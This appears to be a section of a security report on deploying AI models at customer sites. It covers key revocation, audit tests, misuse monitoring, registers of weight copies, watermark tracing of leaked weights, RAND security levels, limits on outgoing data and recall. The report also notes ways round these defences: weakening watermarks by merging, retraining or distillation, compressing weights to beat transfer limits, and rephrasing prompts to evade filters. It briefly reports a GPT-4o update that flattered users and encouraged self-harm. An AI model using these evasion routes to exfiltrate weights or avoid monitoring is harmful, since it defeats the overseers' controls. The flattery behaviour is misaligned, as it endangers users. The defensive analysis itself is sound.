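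A developer can't withdraw access to a model remotely if the message can't reach the machine. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available in October 2026 on its air-gapped, or fully disconnected, platform, which Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The developer of a model at such a site could set the model's authorisation to expire unless someone delivered a new one by hand, but then a missed visit would stop the model. Otherwise the developer has to rely on the operator to switch the model off, as OpenAI presumably does at Los Alamos.

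Google Cloud Dedicated is an intermediate case, run by local partners for customers who want independence from foreign suppliers. 葉 (2026) reports in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* that these partners can keep it running for 12 months without a connection to Google and can block updates. Google plans to offer Gemini there but hasn't given a date. Unless Gemini had its own shorter expiry, a withdrawal could take up to a year to take effect. A partner that blocked an update to avoid an unwanted change could also miss a security fix.

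### Tests for the hospital's racks

The most informative test is a launch that should fail. It requires the supplier's help, a spare machine in the racks and a placeholder key, so that releasing the key by mistake exposes nothing. The supplier's engineers first launch the approved software and confirm that the broker releases the key. They then change one harmless setting that is part of the measurement and relaunch. The broker should withhold the key and record the unfamiliar measurement. Finally, the engineers restore the setting and launch again. If the broker releases the key this time, the changed setting caused the earlier refusal, rather than a fault such as a loose cable or an expired certificate. The engineers should repeat the test with the graphics chip's confidential mode turned off, since WCM's public tests skip that chip's evidence.

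The auditor can add the following tests, most of which also need the supplier.

| Test | Result that supports the supplier's claim |
|---|---|
| Send the broker an old attestation report | The broker refuses it because the challenge is out of date |
| Forward one machine's report from another machine | The second machine can't decrypt the model key |
| Withdraw authorisation from a test copy | The copy stops within the agreed time and can't restart |
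| Set the test machine's clock back | The authorisation still lapses on time |
| Disconnect the racks from the parent Region | The model runs for as long as the contract promises |
| Have a technician try to log in to a host and read its memory | Both attempts fail and appear in a log the hospital can see |
| Enter an invented patient with a very unusual name, then search logs, crash reports, support tickets and regional storage | The name appears only where the hospital meant to store it |
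| Read a drive that a technician is about to remove | It contains only encrypted data, and its serial number matches the disposal record |

The search for the invented patient covers only the places the hospital can see. The auditor can also measure the traffic leaving the racks, but this is much better at detecting stolen weights than stolen prompts. Suppose that staff exchange 20,000 prompts and answers a day with the model, averaging 10 kilobytes each, and that the weights take up one terabyte:

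one day of prompts and answers = 20,000 × 10 kB = 200 MB

1 TB ÷ 200 MB = 5,000 days of prompts and answers

A copy of the weights would stand out in network traffic unless the thief sent it very slowly, but a whole day's conversations could easily go unnoticed among software updates and monitoring data.

Suppliers may refuse, with some justification, to cause deliberate failures on racks in use, because testing revocation could stop a working clinic. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months once the data centre is ready. The group should use that time to agree on the tests, then run them before any patient data goes onto the racks. AWS says it can arrange programmes to monitor and audit access to data, and the group should write these into the contract. After a software update, the auditor should at least confirm the new measurement and repeat the altered launch.

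If a supplier demonstrates a test only on identical machines in its own laboratory, the auditor should report the result as evidence about the design and mark the hospital's racks "not verified". The demonstration could reveal a design flaw, but it can't show that the hospital's machines are configured correctly.

### Who watches for misuse

A developer that sees prompts can look for people who use its model to plan a poisoning or break into computers. If zero operator access works as promised, neither the developer nor AWS can read what a hospital employee asks the model running in the hospital's racks. The model may still refuse a harmful request, but nobody outside the hospital will notice an employee who tries fifty wordings until one works.

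Customers have objected strongly to developers keeping their prompts. Kerner cites reports from September 2026 that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after it changed its data retention policy. A developer that insists on keeping prompts may lose the customers with the most sensitive work, some of whom would move to open-weight models that no developer monitors.

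The hospital is the obvious party to take over the monitoring, and suppliers provide some of the tools. Google's on-premises platform included audit logs and software for detecting harmful content by August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but someone has to turn the logs on and read them. Driggers says Cirrascale's server deletes users' inputs by default when a session ends. This protects privacy, but it would leave an investigator with nothing to read after an incident.

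Local monitoring has weaknesses even with good logs. Doctors have legitimate reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons, and an automatic filter could mistake their questions for misuse. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of 20,000 daily prompts, it would produce 100 false alarms a day. The employee who manages the logs might also be the one misusing the model. And a hospital sees only its own users, whereas a developer with many customers might notice that several accounts are each asking for one part of the same attack.

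The developer could instead put its own filter inside the protected area and let it send out only a daily count of serious alerts. Through attestation, the hospital could confirm that the running filter was the version an independent reviewer had read, with no function for sending text. Even a count discloses a little, and a determined attacker inside the hospital could rephrase requests to avoid the filter. But the developer could learn from the count that a site had a problem without receiving any patient's details, and the contract could then require the hospital to investigate.

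A hospital is a fairly low-risk customer, with identifiable staff and an obvious reason to use the model. Such a customer could reasonably keep encrypted logs on site, have someone outside the IT department review flagged prompts, and tell the developer only how many there were. The same arrangement would be much weaker at a company whose management wanted to misuse the model, since the reviewers would work for that management.

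For customers like that, the developer's main safeguard is to choose carefully which models it installs on their premises. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can choose from several Claude models, but that Claude Fable is available in only a limited number of regions. The restriction may have nothing to do with misuse, but a developer that can't see what people ask a model has good reason to be stricter about who gets the most capable one.

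## Counting copies and tracing leaks

Every customer that receives a model's weights adds at least one place from which they can leak. Suppose that a developer has 50 copies in customers' buildings, and each has a 1% chance of leaking in a year:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Over five years, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 92%. The 1% yearly chance for each copy is an invented figure, and the formula assumes that leaks are independent. If all 50 sites run the same serving software, a single flaw could expose every copy at once, so leaks would be concentrated in fewer but much worse years. The formula also assumes that every copy is equally likely to leak. If one copy is on a forgotten test machine and has a 20% chance of leaking, the yearly figure rises from 39% to 51%, so finding that copy is well worth the effort.

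### Building a register of copies

A register lists every copy of the weights, with its hash, its location and the person responsible for it. The hospital group already knows of five sets of weights for the letters model. The auditor should ask about each of the places below.

| Place | How a copy gets there | What the register should record |
|---|---|---|
| Production servers | Engineers install the 4-bit model | Server name, date of installation |
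| Backups | A nightly job copies every machine | How long the group keeps each backup, who can restore it |
| Test machines | Engineers or auditors load the model in isolation | The date when someone must wipe the machine |
| Caches | Download software may keep its own copy of each file | The folder, and whether the software refills it |
| Departed contractors | A contractor keeps a test copy | The deletion clause, the leaving date, any evidence of deletion |
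| Returned disks | A supplier replaces a failed drive | Serial number, whether the data was encrypted, what happened to the drive |

Backups can make up most of the copies. Thirty full nightly backups of the five sets would add 150 copies, although many backup systems store an unchanged file only once.

The copies don't all need the same protection. RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that guarding particular copies of a model that is already public has no benefit. The hospital has to protect the public base weights from tampering but not from theft. The fine-tuned weights also need protection from theft, because they may contain passages from patients' letters. The adapter is the easiest part to steal, since it might take up only 400 MB for a model of this size. A thief could then download the public base model and merge the two.

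It also helps to make fewer copies. For models that need protection from insiders, RAND suggests that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one, though a hospital could manage with far fewer. Even at AI companies, some researchers still have weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.

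### Searching for unlisted copies

The auditor tests the register by looking for copies that aren't in it. The auditor first searches by size, because the file system already records every file's length in bytes, and then hashes only the files whose length matches a known weight file. If the group stored 500 TB of medical images and other data, hashing all of it at one gigabyte per second would take nearly six days.

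This search misses any copy that someone has converted, compressed or split. The auditor should also examine the opening bytes of every file above about 100 MB, a threshold low enough to include the adapter. GGUF files begin with the letters "GGUF", and safetensors files have a header that lists their tensors. Hashing each tensor separately will catch a copy in which someone changed only the template. To identify a copy whose weights were rounded differently, the auditor needs a lineage test. Someone has to open any encrypted archives so that the auditor can check their contents.

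Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many copies are still missing. Suppose that the engineers list eight copies from memory, the software finds nine, and six are on both lists. The engineers knew about six of the software's nine, or two-thirds, so their eight are probably about two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = 8 × 9 ÷ 6 = 12

copies found = 8 + 9 − 6 = 11

One copy is probably still missing. The true number may well be higher, because a copy on a portable drive in a drawer is hard for both the engineers and the software to find. The auditor can also hide a few harmless test files on a laptop, in a backup and in a shared folder, and count how many the group's search finds.

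### Why proof of deletion is weak

A contractor who has finished work can produce a log of the delete command or sign a certificate of deletion. Neither rules out a copy that an employee made a week earlier. The deletion may also be incomplete. Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the data stays until something overwrites it. Solid-state drives also keep spare blocks that ordinary software can't reach, and data can remain there.

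Encryption gives better evidence if the group plans ahead by sending the contractor encrypted files and keeping control of the key. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in the contractor's backups, provided that nobody saved the key or a decrypted copy. A member of staff can watch a failed disk being shredded and note its serial number, which proves that one disk is gone. The auditor should write "the contractor stated that it had deleted its copy, and we inspected one wiped server", not "no copy remains".

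### Two leaks compared

The Mistral leak of January 2024 came from a customer's copy. VentureBeat reports that a user called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face on about 28 January, and that a link appeared on the forum 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised, watermarked version of an old model.

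Mistral evidently knew the copy came from a customer. It may have learned this from the watermark, but Mensch didn't explain how the mark worked, and access records or a confession could also have revealed it. The watermark didn't deter the employee or stop anyone from using the file, and somebody soon published an unquantised version. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get the model removed. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mensch only suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". A lineage test can show that the leaked model descends from Llama 2, but it would give the same result for every customer's copy, so a developer needs marks that differ between customers to find out whose copy leaked.

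In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, apparently without obtaining the weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day it was announced. The group, which included an Anthropic contractor, guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a supplier of AI training services. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

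Unlike Mistral, Anthropic could end this kind of access by closing accounts or moving the model, and might learn from its logs what the group had asked. A register of copies wouldn't have revealed the weakness, because nobody had made an extra copy. The hospital also needs a list of everyone who can send requests to its models, including contractors and suppliers' test systems. That list may be long even if few companies have access. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner of Contrast Security estimated that thousands of people within them could use it.

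### Marking each customer's copy

Some developers watermark a model's text by changing how the serving software chooses each token. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone who has the weights can run them with different software and produce text without the mark. To trace a leak, the developer has to put the mark into the weights.

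GaussMark, one of the methods they tested, adds a small random number to each weight in a chosen part of the model. A secret key generates these numbers, so a developer could give every customer a copy made with a different key. To test a piece of text, the developer works out in which direction each marked weight would have to move to make the text more likely. It then measures how well these directions, written g, agree with the secret numbers, written e:

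score = (e · g) ÷ (σ × length of g)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the secret numbers. For unmarked text, the score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time. A developer that compares a text with 50 customers' keys should require a score of about 3.1 to keep the overall chance of accusing an innocent customer below 5%.

These marks make the earlier hash check harder because they give each customer's files different hashes. The developer has to sign a separate manifest for each customer, and two hospitals can't compare hashes to confirm that they received the same model.

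### How well the marks survive

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, altered it in various ways, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens from each version. The table gives the share of texts in which they detected the watermark, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. They made the "distilled" watermark by training the model to imitate a watermarked one.

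| Change to the model | Distilled mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge that is mostly the unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Adapter training on maths, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% |
| Training all weights on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
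| Training all weights on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantisation and pruning are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so they tend to preserve the mark too. A merge that is mostly the unmarked original damages the mark most, followed by training all the weights on a broad range of text. A real thief usually couldn't make such merges, because a customer of a closed model doesn't have the unmarked original. After training on maths, the mark was weaker in mathematical text than in general text, so someone testing a leaked copy of the letters model should ask it for something other than letters.

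Later methods have improved on some of these results. *OpenStamp* (2026) introduces a mark that survived fine-tuning better than three others, though all four weakened. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that merging two fine-tuned versions of a model marked with its method restored some of the signal that fine-tuning had removed.

Quantisation can weaken a mark. *MarkTune* (2025) uses a stricter detector, which wrongly flags only 1% of unmarked texts. Its detection rate fell from 96% to 75% at 8 bits, and to 58% after an equal merge. *VertMark* (2026) reports that its mark held at 8 bits but became much weaker in several tests at 4 bits, where the text-generating models also lost much of their usefulness.

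A low detection rate matters less if the developer can query the leaked model as often as it likes. Suppose a thief trains the GaussMark copy on web text, and the detector then flags only 29% of its texts. In 1,000 texts, the developer would expect about 290 alerts, compared with about 50 from an unmarked model, which would rarely produce more than 64. If the developer had only one document from the copy, the detector would usually miss the mark.

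The developer has an even stronger test if it gets hold of the leaked file. It can subtract its original weights from the leaked ones and compare the difference with each customer's secret numbers. If there are n marked weights, and the thief's changes are r times as large as the mark and unrelated to it, the expected score is:

√n ÷ √(1 + r²)

With 45 million marked weights and changes ten times as large as the mark, the score would be about 670. The thief could still hide the mark by shuffling the model's hidden units, until the developer matched them up again. If the thief instead trained a new model on the leaked one's answers, there would be no marked weights to compare. Casper and colleagues list this technique, called distillation, as a weakness of even the more robust marks.

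A match identifies which copy leaked but doesn't show who took it. An intruder, a contractor or a technician could have taken the hospital's copy, so the group would want to check its own access records before it accepted the blame.

### Which attackers a customer's site can stop

RAND sorts protection for weights into five security levels, with requirements informed by its interviews with 32 experts. It includes on-premises deployment among the settings that need protection.

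| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Regular searches for unapproved copies, or a way to prevent them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff, except on an isolated network or under a strict output limit |
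| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

A well-run hospital could probably reach SL2 for its letters model. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and an insider leaked Mistral's model. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. A hospital group with 10,000 employees would need 500 security staff. RAND clearly had AI developers in mind, and a large developer can afford such a team.

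The sealed racks are harder to assign to a security level. They use confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4, but RAND wants it to withstand physical attacks, and the graphics chips of 2024 didn't. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues found in March 2026 that chip makers still excluded physical attacks from their commercial threat models (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*). The racks may therefore stop a remote criminal group better than the hospital's own servers do, but fail against a state that can send someone into the building. The developer can put guards and its own staff around the machines in its own data centre, so it should assume that a customer's site will stop fewer attackers and consider this when deciding which models to send.

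RAND's later work doesn't change this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the security levels to know-how, such as training methods, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. Thiergart and colleagues develop only SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024. They want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft forbids any connection to outside networks, which would rule out racks that a cloud company manages remotely.

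### Limiting outgoing data

A large model takes a long time to steal over a slow connection. For a model of one terabyte:

at 10 gigabits per second: 8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

at one gigabyte per day: 1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB = 1,000 days

The first figure applies if the thief can use the whole connection, and the second if the limit covers everything leaving the racks, including software logs and maintenance traffic. Both assume that the thief needs the full file. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, made the same calculation for a two-terabyte model and got 2,000 days, but noted that compression could shorten this.

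Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, partly because a thief can tolerate slow decompression. A transfer that takes 1,000 days uncompressed would then take 63 days or even 10. RAND advises developers to set limits on outgoing data as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. For SL4, it gives the example of a limit of 5% of the model's size per year, or about 137 MB a day for one terabyte. At that rate, a copy compressed a hundredfold would still take 73 days to transfer, which gives someone time to notice the theft.

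Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both views could be right for different sites. In the discussion of *text compression can help secure model weights*, one commenter estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model, so a limit would delay a thief by only about a day. Another replies that the thief would have to displace all the normal traffic, which people would notice. The hospital's racks handle about 200 MB of prompts and answers a day. If half of that is answers, normal use fits within RAND's limit. In this one respect, a customer's site is easier to defend than the developer's public service.

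The limit has to apply to total bytes sent, because intruders know how to stay below a limit on file size. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* lists many examples, including a group that split its archives to get around a 5 MB limit. Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder goes undetected. A network limit doesn't prevent someone from carrying out a disk.

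A limit of one gigabyte a day would do little to protect the letters model, because someone could copy out its 400 MB adapter in under ten hours. The group should block all outgoing connections from the machines that hold the adapter, except those the letters service needs inside the hospital.

### What recall can mean

The developer of an open-weight model can request a recall but cannot enforce one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The developer of such a model can delete its repository, publish the hashes of the faulty files and ask hubs to remove copies, but it then depends on customers to act.

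The hospital can recall a faulty model from its own systems. Engineers remove the faulty version's hash from the approved list, so that servers refuse to load it, and use the register to find each copy. They use the bill of materials to identify the merged and 4-bit models that descend from that version. Backups that contain it need a warning label, because restoring a server from one could bring the faulty model back. The auditor can ask for a rehearsal with an old version and time how long it takes to account for every copy.

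If a closed model runs in sealed racks, the developer can withdraw the key, and each copy should stop when its authorisation runs out. If 48 of 50 sites confirm that the model has stopped, the developer should treat the other two as still running until their authorisations expire. A decrypted copy outside the racks needs no authorisation, so withdrawing the key has no effect on it. The developer can sue whoever leaked the files and ask websites to remove them, but it has no more power to recall that copy than if it had published the weights.
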